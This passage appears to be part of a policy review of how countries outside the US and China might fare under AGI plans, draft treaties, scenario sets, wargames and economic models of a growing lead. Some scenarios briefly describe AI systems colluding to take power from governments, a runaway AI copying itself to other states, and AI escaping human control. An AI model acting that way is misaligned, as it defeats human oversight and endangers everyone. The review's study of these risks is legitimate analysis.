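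If nobody carried out the threat, the danger would be a very fast intelligence explosion, because the deal holds back software while computing power keeps growing. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Forethought calculates that an explosion taking a year before the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly, which might be more stable but would leave the two powers with few new data centres to offer the observers.

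### The less favoured plans

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises four alternatives outlined by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan B, the US sabotages Chinese AI to gain time. Under Plan C, the US uses up its lead to work on safety, roughly as in *AI 2027*. Plan D is an open race, and Plan S is a complete shutdown.

Third countries hardly appear in the first three plans. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an earlier guest post by Marsh for the same group, labels the plans slightly differently. One outcome it considers for a race is that the US imposes its will on China "(and the rest of the world)". Marsh's version of Plan B involves sabotaging AGI projects that refuse to cooperate. The example given is Chinese, but the policy might also apply to an uncooperative project in another country, such as France. If private companies run the race, Marsh expects even the US government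 to have little oversight, and foreign governments would presumably have less.

Plan S would treat countries more equally, since nobody would build superintelligence, but there would be much less new wealth to share. The paper is sympathetic to the plan but describes it as unstable and hard to get agreement on.

They don't expect their preferred plan to be adopted either. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they see a 3 to 15 per cent chance that governments adopt Plan A and, if they do, about a 48 per cent chance that the deal collapses or is seriously damaged within ten years. The observers would therefore have roughly a 2 to 8 per cent chance of enjoying its benefits for a full decade.

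### A treaty with two vetoes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that closely resembles Plan S in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They consider a halt the only acceptable response to the risk of extinction.

The US and China are the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. Each can veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. The council may invite other countries to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they cannot vote. Only council members pay for the regular budget.

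The treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs above 10²² operations need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. India, for example, would have no right to approve a training run in California. An Indian company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would have to hand over its code, give the technical body access to its data and wait for both inspectors to sign, even though the run would take only about ten weeks on $500,000 worth of chips.

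Countries could keep using the models they already have, including open-weight ones. The technical body could also exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the US or China objected. Of the six outcomes, this is rationed access, with the US and China controlling access to new models.

Countries that refused to join would be worse off, because they could not buy AI chips and might face sanctions and visa bans. If one tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the project, and the other members would have to help or at least not interfere. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join willingly once they understand the danger, encouraged by security benefits and access to AI infrastructure.

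Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, follow the rules of an AI agreement without being a member. Taiwan already does this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is not a party to the treaty, but it accepts inspections and says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles.

### How many countries should decide?

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join the treaty but as few as possible to be in charge of changing it, because the technology may change quickly. As a rough illustration, suppose each council member has a veto and a 90 per cent chance of independently approving an urgent change. A council of two would adopt the change 81 per cent of the time, and a council of ten only 35 per cent.

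This is a good argument against giving many countries a veto, but it does not rule out letting them vote. The board of governors that oversees nuclear inspections, which Scher and colleagues cite as a model, has 35 members and decides most questions by majority. The treaty also lets the head of the technical body change the limits for thirty days before the council approves, so the response to an emergency would not have to wait for a long debate.

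The drafters also disagree with Alexander about how much other countries matter. They estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given capability by about two thirds a year. If that continued, far more countries could break the agreement after a decade, and the US and China would need their cooperation more.

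Forethought describes a problem Plan A would face if a third power such as Europe caught up. Europe's data centres would have to be in two groups, one within reach of the US and the other within reach of China. The US could no longer destroy all of Europe's AI by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe might even work together on superintelligence, and the US would be unable to stop them. This is a reason to keep other countries weak, but in the scenario they have 45 per cent of the world's computing power by 2040, so the problem could arise even if Europe never sat on any council.

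In *Why Europe Must Build Sovereign AI Or Risk Irrelevance*, the blogger ignacyr complains that Europe's role in Plan A is "close to non-existent" and wants Europe to build its own AI. Europe would benefit from doing so under the treaty if it moved early enough. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit states with significant power or leverage over AI, and leave the details to negotiation. Once Europe had signed, the limits on training would make that leverage very hard to acquire. Governments that expected such a treaty would therefore have a reason to speed up their AI programmes before signing, contrary to the drafters' aims.

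### Rules in return for safety

Countries with no serious AI project would give up little under either plan. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. Ghana would share that risk but few of the gains, so a halt would be worth having even if Ghana had no vote. India and France would give up more, because they might hope to build advanced AI themselves. Chip-making countries could do very well under Plan A, which multiplies the world's computing power, and much worse under a treaty that caps training.

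Other countries would also lose some privacy under Plan A. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that almost all AI would run in data centres where governments could read what users type. Deletion of user data would be guaranteed for at most 100,000 top-end chips' worth of computing power, about a millionth of the total the plan eventually allows. A ban on advanced open-weight models would remove the obvious alternative. One commenter thinks European governments would need somewhere to process state secrets, and would audit one another's data centres until they could trust them. The critic doubts that foreigners would get the same protection. Brazil, for example, might have to build its own system or let other governments see its officials' work.

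Another commenter in the same discussion argues that any plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves. The US and China could agree on inspections and chip controls but leave out the data centres and income for everyone else. A reasonable reply is that public research would expose such a change, but exposure would not reverse it. The observers' best protection might be the rivalry between the two powers, as long as each wanted their support against the other.

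## Scenario sets and exercises by institutes and governments

Plan A and the draft treaty each follow a single course of events, so readers cannot easily tell which assumptions leave other countries without a vote. Scenario sets vary some of those assumptions, and exercises add the choices of real people.

### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues tested early versions of their 2025 scenarios in 26 interviews with AI researchers, foreign policy thinkers and former officials. The final eight scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is and in who gains. Either several actors race closely or one actor leads, and the gains go to the United States, its adversaries, neither of them, or nobody because development stops before AGI arrives. The table's last column is an interpretation, since Pavel and colleagues do not classify what happens to American allies.

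| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Who gains | Nearest outcome for US allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | The US | Access, with some say over the rules |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | US adversaries | Rationed access from one of two suppliers |
| The Wild Frontier | Many actors | Neither side | AGI of their own, amid shared disorder |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors, until a treaty | Nobody | No AGI, and inspections |
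| The New '90s | The US | The US | Rationed access |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China | China | Weaker American protection |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | Neither side | Shared catastrophe |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The US, until a crisis | Nobody | Shared catastrophe, if war follows |

Allies and neutral countries have no category of their own in the second dimension. Pavel and colleagues considered a further result, in which the US and its adversaries both gain relative to the rest of the world, but merged it into the first two categories because such gains usually favour one side. That makes sense for a reader in Washington, but it hides what may matter most to Indonesia. If the American and Chinese economies both grew tenfold while Indonesia's doubled, the balance between the two powers would stay the same, but Indonesia's economy would shrink by 80 per cent relative to each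 of theirs.

None of the final eight scenarios follows a country left out of the leading group. An early scenario that the interviewers presented to the experts came closer, with one country or alliance dominating and others "left out in the AGI cold".

Allies do best in the scenario with a coalition of democracies. Companies and laboratories in the US, Europe, China and Japan build AGI. It helps defenders as much as attackers, so the military balance holds. American and European regulators agree on a common approach that lets companies deploy AGI quickly in both markets. The US and its allies also deny China and Russia chips, data and other inputs, and their economic and military lead over the two countries grows.

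Washington shares the gains because it does not control the chip supply chain alone and needs allies to help keep chips from its adversaries, as Japan and South Korea have done with export controls on China. Pavel and colleagues warn that a split among the allies would undermine the scenario. A country like the Netherlands would therefore have bargaining power, but the scenario does not describe the bargaining or specify what the Dutch would get for giving up Chinese customers. The common rules suggest that European governments have some say over AGI in their own market, but they probably have none over how American companies build it.

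The scenario also leaves out countries that are neither allies nor adversaries, such as Brazil. Pavel and colleagues compare AGI to the internet, which the US spread among its allies first and which eventually reached everyone. If the comparison holds, Brazil would get AGI late, after others had written the rules.

Pavel and colleagues are unsure whether leading in AI brings a lasting advantage, because a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits. An ally could then fall out with Washington without losing much. But they add that a follower without enough computing power might never catch up. The ally would then have to stay on good terms with whoever controls the chips.

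### "The New '90s" and "Cold War 2"

In "The New '90s", AI is much better at finding flaws in software than at fixing them. The US government decides that widespread AGI would be too dangerous and takes direct control of its development. Everyone else builds AGI more than a year later and is years behind in using it. The US decides who has access and how to distribute the benefits.

In this scenario, Pavel and colleagues group all "actors outside the United States" together, so Britain and Japan have no better claim to AGI than Argentina. One reason is that the US depends far less on the rest of the world. It no longer needs anything in return for AGI, so it can share the technology selectively, from a position of control.

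This scenario differs from the coalition of democracies in at least two ways: AGI favours attackers, and the US is more self-sufficient. It is therefore hard to tell which change makes the allies lose their influence. It would be informative to have a mixed case in which the US government keeps tight control of AGI for safety reasons but still relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and so has to offer those countries something. Aschenbrenner assumes roughly this situation in his account of an inner circle of allies, but none of RAND's eight scenarios covers it.

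The scenario's name refers to the years after the Cold War, when the US had no equal and most of its allies were safe and increasingly rich. Pavel and colleagues also compare the scenario to Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution, which let Britain project power around the world. For India, that power meant colonial rule. The two comparisons suggest very different futures for a country without AGI, and the scenario is compatible with both.

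In "Cold War 2", AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. The US and China crowd out everyone else and end up with roughly equal systems. RAND counts this as a gain for America's adversaries because the US loses its clear economic and military edge. Both powers court other countries with investments, infrastructure projects and partnerships, and each tries to lock them into using its AGI.

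Having two suppliers ought to help countries such as Vietnam or Kenya. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Washington makes its best offer to allies after a rival supplier appears. But lock-in would limit the benefit. Once a country's hospitals, ministries and armed forces all ran on Chinese AGI, it could no longer credibly threaten to switch, so it would have to secure good terms before signing. Pavel and colleagues do not follow any country through this choice, but they describe rising tension around Taiwan and the South China Sea, where autonomous ships and aircraft make an accidental war more likely. The Philippines and Vietnam might receive generous offers but also be closest to any fighting.

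### The other five RAND scenarios

In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap and spreads to allied states, hostile states, companies and criminals. Allies benefit little from this equal access. No government can cut off another's supply, but all lose power to groups that use AGI against them.

"The Corked Bottle" begins with an AI accident that damages, for example, critical infrastructure. Countries agree to restrict AGI and let inspectors into their data centres, but the US and China secretly continue with slower programmes. A country that complied, such as Canada, would fall behind them. The draft treaty faces the same danger because it makes the US and Chinese governments the judges of every country's compliance.

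In "Authoritarian Advantage", China offers countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. RAND is more specific here about what a leader would give poorer countries than in either scenario in which the US wins. The US turns to protectionism, which strains its relations with allies whose economies depend on China, and unrest at home leaves it less able to act abroad.

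The remaining two scenarios leave little room for diplomacy. In "The AGI Coup", AI systems work together to take power from every government. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears permanent decline and may threaten Taiwan to stop the US from pulling further ahead. Pavel and colleagues point out that any powerful state with the same fear might escalate. Such states could include Russia, which has nuclear weapons and no realistic hope of leading in AI.

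### Europe in a slowdown and under "Big AI"

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) gives Europe a larger part than RAND does. The five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI* differ mainly in whether automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. CFG concludes that AI may concentrate power among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners, and that this threatens the sovereignty of others, particularly the EU.

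Europe does well at first in "Plateau", where AI companies run short of good training data. European governments announce projects worth billions of euros, often with private money from the Middle East, and one member state's leading company nearly matches its American and Chinese rivals by the end of 2025. A trade war makes data centres more expensive in the US. From late 2026 developers learn to shrink good models enough to run on a phone, and communities adapt open models to their own languages. Military planners decide that AI will not bring a decisive advantage, and talk of an arms race fades.

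The two endings depend on one training run, in which an American-style frontier company uses five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In "A bright winter" the result is disappointing, AI shares crash, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and ordinary tool. Europe has not overtaken anyone, but it no longer matters much who leads. The six outcomes do not fit this future well, because the leader has little that others cannot get elsewhere.

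In "Decentralised mayhem" the training run succeeds. An American competitor soon publishes a model of similar ability, with safeguards against misuse. EU governments see no reason to restrict it, since open models let them use AI in public services without sending sensitive data abroad. In December 2027 a research group breaks the safeguards, and criminals use the model to attack small companies, shops and local governments. The US, the EU and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what the largest models used in 2026. By mid-2028 small businesses have to buy protection from the companies that sell closed models. Europe helps write the new rules but loses the open models that had made it independent.

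In "Big AI", Europe loses its alternatives earlier. China lacks hardware, and Europe stalls because its governments disagree. In 2027 a series of deepfake crises pushes the US towards restricting open models, and a few companies take control of the market. One ending, "Silicon blackmail", is about what would happen if those companies became too powerful for any government to challenge. A company would then ration Europe's access, and a promise from the White House would be worth much less.

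CFG's "Big AI" scenario starts with Europe already divided, so it cannot show that concentration causes the divisions. It does show how exposed Europe would be if it relied on models that someone else could stop publishing. Daan Juijn and Bengüsu Özcan, who co-wrote the scenario set, also co-wrote *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a preparedness report to the European Council, ideally within six months, because AGI may be near.

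### Britain's scenarios from 2023

The British government started on its first set of scenarios much earlier. Between April and September 2023, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts on frontier AI and how it might develop up to 2030. The full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it until April 2025.

An annex to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* scores the scenarios from one to five on capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. None of these factors measures Britain's own access to models, so the scoring does not distinguish Britain from other users. Like them, it can get advanced AI when it is widely available and may struggle to do so when a few organisations control it.

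Access and capability also have separate scores, so better AI does not necessarily mean that fewer countries can have it. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" both score five for capability, but the first scores five for access and the second only one.

However, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and the "AI 'Wild West'", which both have the top score for access, score only one and two for safety. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scores five for safety but one for access. It also has the lowest score for global cooperation, so Britain could not count on an international agreement to help it obtain the models. The scores don't show whether the British government could get special treatment from an American supplier in that situation, as the AI Security Institute did when it tested Claude Mythos in 2026.

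### A day in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. The participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota summarised the day in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

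The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three options for the number of leading developers, which gives 30 possible futures for 2030, and chose five of them. In the first, AI stops improving but spreads widely. In the second, AI comes close to AGI and might reach it at any time. The other three involve superintelligence controlled by several actors, by one actor, or by nobody.

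Even in the first of these futures, where AI is cheap and available to anyone with a phone, countries risk falling behind others, mainly by being slow to use it. Cheap autonomous weapons might let some weaker states improve their position, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect these weapons to favour rich and technologically advanced states overall.

The gaps widen as AI approaches AGI. Countries that adopt it quickly overtake others in wealth and military power, as also happens in RAND's work on decisive economic advantage. Participants worried that middle powers would be caught between rival blocs. But adopting AI as fast as possible is dangerous, because countries might put unreliable systems in charge of important infrastructure or lose the skills to manage without them, as the Dutch do in Clingendael's scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that a country could choose a sensible pace by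 itself while its competitors went faster, so Canada would need an agreement that slowed everyone down.

In the scenario where one actor dominates, whoever controls the only superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over everyone else. When the US was in control, participants expected many people to be able to pay for access, but thought the owner would keep the most advanced and dangerous uses for itself. They imagined that one company's chief executive would have ultimate control. They saw the main danger as a nuclear attack by a rival trying to stop the US before the gap grew too large.

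Their suggestions included diplomatic and economic sanctions against the owner. Canada sells most of its exports to the US, so it would be sanctioning its largest customer just as that customer became all-powerful. A warning beforehand might be more useful, but Canada would still need partners to make it credible.

Participants were much more afraid of China. One called Chinese control the worst thing that could possibly happen, and the group identified no benefits. Several saw the US as an ally whose values Canada shared. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some replied that the practical approach was to hope to be on America's good side. At the time, President Trump was saying publicly that Canada should become the 51st American state. When discussing two rival superintelligences, participants listed the risk that the leading countries would annex territory.

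Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest preventing domination by putting superintelligence under an international body that includes several military superpowers. If one of them tried to seize it, the others could retaliate. Canada is not a military superpower, so it would depend on the others' willingness to act, but that might still be safer than depending on one president. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also suggest that if the leading powers refuse to cooperate, other governments can prepare agreements for them to join later.

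### American players and absent allies

Participants in RAND's Day After AGI exercises play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the adviser's staff presents possible responses.

Predd and colleagues ran the Two Moonshots crisis six times. In it, American intelligence agencies first tell the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

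The players had to judge whether both claims were true and what to do if they were. Many wanted to help American companies with investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data. Some also favoured hindering China's progress, but those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

The published summary of the six runs does not mention consulting allies, sharing AGI with them or asking them to tighten their export controls. Some players may have raised these ideas, but RAND did not include them among the main lessons. Even the cooperative response is a bargain between the US and China. The secret deals in *AI 2027* and the phone call in Plan A follow the same pattern, but in Two Moonshots real people, many of whom might be in a position to influence policy, concentrated on the two leading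 states.

The design helps to explain this, because players receive two pieces of news, one about China and one about an American company, and neither requires an answer from an ally. The discussion might have gone differently if the second turn had included an urgent call from the Japanese prime minister. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these simulations, some for international partners, so it could test whether such a call changes the discussion.

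European exercises reveal problems that are easier to miss in Washington. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments in a crisis depended on what the AI developer chose to tell them. They also needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could make public funding and procurement contracts conditional on developers sharing more information. Governments would have to set those conditions before a crisis, while developers still want the funding.

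### What difference speed and concentration make

Concentration of AGI development usually hurts other countries, but the effect depends on whether the leader still needs them. In RAND's coalition of democracies, allies can help or obstruct the US because their factories supply the chips. In "The New '90s", allies lack this leverage, and their access depends on US goodwill. Having more developers does not necessarily help other countries. In one version of the Ottawa scenarios, five companies have superintelligence, one of them based outside the US and China. That company's home country gains little because the companies influence or control their governments.

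Slow AI progress gives other countries time, but they may not use it well. In CFG's "Plateau", Europe approaches the frontier because progress slows and open models are available. In the Ottawa scenario with the slowest progress, some countries still decline because they adopt AI too late. If progress is fast and one state controls the resulting AI, other countries may lose their independence. If everyone has it, they may face attacks from criminals and companies as well as foreign armies.

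The clearest difference between the exercises and the written sets is that the exercises contain less cooperation. Pavel and colleagues consider allied cooperation critical to the best American outcome, but the main lessons of Two Moonshots do not mention it. In Ottawa, Canadian officials and experts hoped for American goodwill but identified little that Canada could offer in return. If both groups behaved this way in reality, the United States would not think to ask its allies for help, nor would Canada think to set terms for providing it.

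### Why the results are not probabilities

RAND asked its experts which of the early scenarios they thought most likely, but gave no probabilities for the final eight. The Ottawa organisers preferred extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They thought it highly unlikely that people would control superintelligence, but included two futures in which people do because some companies and governments are counting on it. The futures in which Canada's relations with the US matter most are therefore ones that Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider unlikely.

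They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would justify preparing for it. The argument concerns how much risk a government should accept, and it would also hold if the chance were much higher.

Repeating an exercise does not show how likely its events are either, because the organisers wrote them. If all six groups in Two Moonshots had recommended a faster American programme, that would have suggested only that similar people would react similarly to the same news. Girven, writing about the exercises for RAND, describes their aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

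The scenario sets don't assign probabilities, but they can still guide spending. A large European computing cluster would be valuable in "Big AI", where a few companies control the best models, but much less valuable in "A bright winter", where a good model runs on a phone. Conditions on public AI contracts would be useful in both scenarios and cost far less than a cluster.

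## Models of what a growing lead does to other countries

Scenario sets rarely explain why one future goes badly for Canada and another goes well. Several papers instead argue from stated premises, so a reader who doubts a conclusion can look for the premise behind it. They all start with a leader that is pulling ahead, but they differ on what keeps the lead growing.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that no international agreement prevents states from developing dangerous AI. It then argues in four steps:

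1. AI systems take over the tasks that limit the speed of AI research.
2. From then on, a state's progress in every strategic field depends on how good its best AI is at AI research.
3. The state with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead keeps widening.
4. A wide enough lead brings overwhelming military power.

If these assumptions hold, the US and China are likely to race, and the race can end in three ways: one country permanently dominates the world, the losing country attacks before it is too late, or the AI escapes human control and humanity dies out or permanently loses power. War is most likely if the losing country can foresee its defeat, either because AI progress is easy to predict or because the leader fails to hide its programme.

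Middle powers can neither compete in this race nor stop it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold supplies that AI research needs, but the paper expects the superpowers to replace those supplies within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but AI research has no obvious line for a rival to cross, and a government cannot carry out a nuclear threat in small steps. France, for example, would have to decide whether to start a nuclear war over one more American training run.

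The paper calls the remaining option the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower. The wager succeeds only if the superpower reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rivals and then respects its ally's sovereignty, which nothing would force it to do.

Suppose, for illustration, that Japan estimates its patron has a 0.5 chance of coming first. If the patron comes first, it has a 0.7 chance of keeping control of its AI. If it also keeps control, it has a 0.8 chance of having avoided a major war, and if it has, there is a 0.6 chance that it respects Japan's sovereignty. Japan's wager then has a 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.168 chance of success, or about one in six, even though each step is at least as likely to go right as wrong.

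Helping the patron may not improve these odds. If Japanese chip materials raised the chance of victory to 0.6 but alarmed the rival enough to lower the chance of peace to 0.67, the result would be 0.169, almost the same as before.

A one-in-six chance might still be the best available, because war and runaway AI would also harm neutral countries. If one of the two superpowers always comes first, then with the same numbers the winner keeps control and avoids war with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Neutrality is the better choice if the winner would respect a neutral country more than 30 per cent of the time. If the rival would spare its enemy's allies one time in five, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. Siding with a superpower therefore makes most sense for a country that expects one to treat it much better than the other would.

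Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, is more positive about aligning with a superpower. In its account, the United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence and became the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme to build AI data centres. The Emirates used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to secure access to advanced models. Chatham House considers the country a valued partner, "not a vassal state". This describes the present, when American companies want Emirati money and electricity, but the bet on alignment concerns a later time, when a superpower with superintelligence might need neither.

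Middle powers could also lose influence if AI stalled before it could automate research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* does not forecast this case in detail, but it warns that these countries would lose diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies automated much of their economies.

The argument's opening assumption is open to dispute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model the superpowers' choices and finds conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. Under those conditions, a middle power might do better to press both superpowers for an agreement than to side with one.

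### From anarchy to hierarchy

Scholars of international relations call the world anarchic because no authority stands above states. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy. If the AI escaped human control, it might end up at the top instead.

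A change from anarchy to hierarchy would matter most to weaker states. Under anarchy, a country that fears its patron can look for another one or ally with its neighbours. Vietnam, for example, can try to get along with both Washington and Beijing. In a hierarchy there is no second patron, so the last condition of the Vassal's Wager depends entirely on the winner's goodwill.

The three risks in the title are that the US could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. These match the first three conditions of the wager. The fourth, that the US will respect other countries' sovereignty, is missing because Rendall and colleagues are advising the US itself. They say little about third countries, though they suggest that weaker nuclear states might let AI make launch decisions if they were losing ground. They also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a runaway AI could send copies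 of itself to governments with little to lose, much as Agent-4 does in the AI Futures Project's later scenario.

Rendall and colleagues report serious doubts about a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. By contrast, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. The two views are compatible, since a country might dominate computer networks without being able to find every submarine.

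Rendall and colleagues think China does not obviously behave as if it were racing, but might start if it believed America was. The Vassal's Wager could then be self-defeating, because each ally that joined the American side would give China another reason to race.

They recommend that states share research on AI safety, as the US did when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Britain or Canada could do some of this research. In the illustrative calculation, raising the chance of keeping control from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the overall probability from 0.168 to 0.216. Unlike a shipment of chip materials, safety research would not give the rival much cause for alarm.

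### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also dominate the world without threatening anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could keep growing until it produced more than 99 per cent of world output. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

Shares of world output can change quickly when growth rates differ. Suppose the leader produces 26 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. If world output starts at 100, the leader's output rises from 26 to 358 in ten years, and everyone else's rises from 74 to 99. The leader passes half of the total after about four and a half years and has about 78 per cent after ten. People elsewhere are on average about a third richer by then, if their population stays the same,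 but their countries make up a much smaller share of the world economy. The gap between American and European growth in *Europe 2031* is far smaller, and would raise the ratio between the two economies by only about a quarter in ten years.

The example assumes that one country grows much faster, and Davidson tries to explain why it might. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, so an American economy eight times as large as the British one stays about eight times as large. AGI that can also do physical work would change this. A country could turn its output into more AI and robots, which would produce still more output, and its growth would speed up as its economy got bigger.

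Davidson models economic growth with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy eight times as large grows eight times as fast. If Britain started growing at 0.5 per cent a year and the US at 4 per cent, the American economy would be 36 times as large as the British one after twenty years. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

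The formula treats each country as self-contained, but countries trade, and a trading bloc grows as a unit. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so it would face a bloc three times its size, and could outgrow the rest only if it first reached more than half. Davidson finds this plausible because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 25:75 to 200:75, the US would have 73 per cent of world output, close to Davidson's figure of about 70.

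The leader would then have to stop trading with the others, or trade only on terms that kept it ahead. This would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips by itself. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. But if output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in less than two years. The leader could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

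Davidson is more worried about diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to other countries. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies already developed elsewhere. A leader that sells access to its AI lets foreigners train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the US. If American AI taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, the robots and much of the know-how would be in Germany.

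To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. Davidson doubts that it would try, except perhaps after a small group had seized power. He thinks a bloc of the US and its allies is more likely to try. The bloc already produces more than half of world output, and it could extend its current chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Membership of such a bloc might not protect a small ally for long. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Denmark could help to exclude China and later be excluded itself. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, but a small ally would want a stronger guarantee.

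Even a very large lead might be temporary. If technology eventually reached its limits, the leader would stop growing and others could catch up. The leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space while still ahead. Far more energy is available there, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources. If it could not, claiming them would preserve its lead without increasing it.

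Davidson remains unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader below 90 per cent of world output. Replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that leaks and spying would stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. Even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But secrecy would not stop foreigners from taking a robot apart, so the argument applies better to AI software than to the goods AI helps to make.

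### When a lead lasts and when it fades

Sytsma's model of a leader and a follower treats the strength of diffusion as an unknown. If there is enough hardware and investment adjusts quickly, two equations describe what happens after the initial head start ends:

- Yearly change in the technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap
- Yearly change in the deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

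Deployment means how widely a country uses AI. A negative *a* means that the follower catches up by copying, and a negative *d* means that it catches up in deployment. The value of *b* measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and *c* measures how strongly better AI increases deployment. The lead fades only if catching up outweighs these last two effects, which reinforce each other. This requires *a* + *d* to be negative and *a* × *d* to be greater than *b* × *c*.

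Two of Sytsma's sample cases show the difference. In the first, AI progress hits a wall. Both catch-up rates are −0.25, while *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. The product of the catch-up rates, 0.0625, is greater than the product of *b* and *c*, 0.005, so the lead fades. In the second, catching up is nearly as fast, at −0.2, but *b* and *c* are both 0.9. The products are now 0.04 and 0.81, so the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly.

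An intelligence explosion makes *a* positive, and the lead then grows whatever the other values are, because Sytsma always treats *d* as negative. A hardware shortage can slow the leader, but it can also protect a leader that outspends the follower on chips. If investment is slow, the income gap still widens, but later.

About 80 per cent of Sytsma's simulations end with a growing lead. With fast investment and a three-month head start, the leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 per cent of cases. With a two-year head start, this rises to 62 per cent. To open a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year, which is roughly the difference in the illustration where the leader grows at 30 per cent.

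These percentages depend heavily on the values Sytsma chose to test. The simulations draw *a* at random from −0.30 to 0.50, a range that makes it positive in five cases out of eight. An intelligence explosion occurs in 96 per cent of the cases that reach a hundredfold gap, so extreme dominance is much less likely if such an explosion is unlikely. When the lead grows but stays below a hundredfold, the leader is on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

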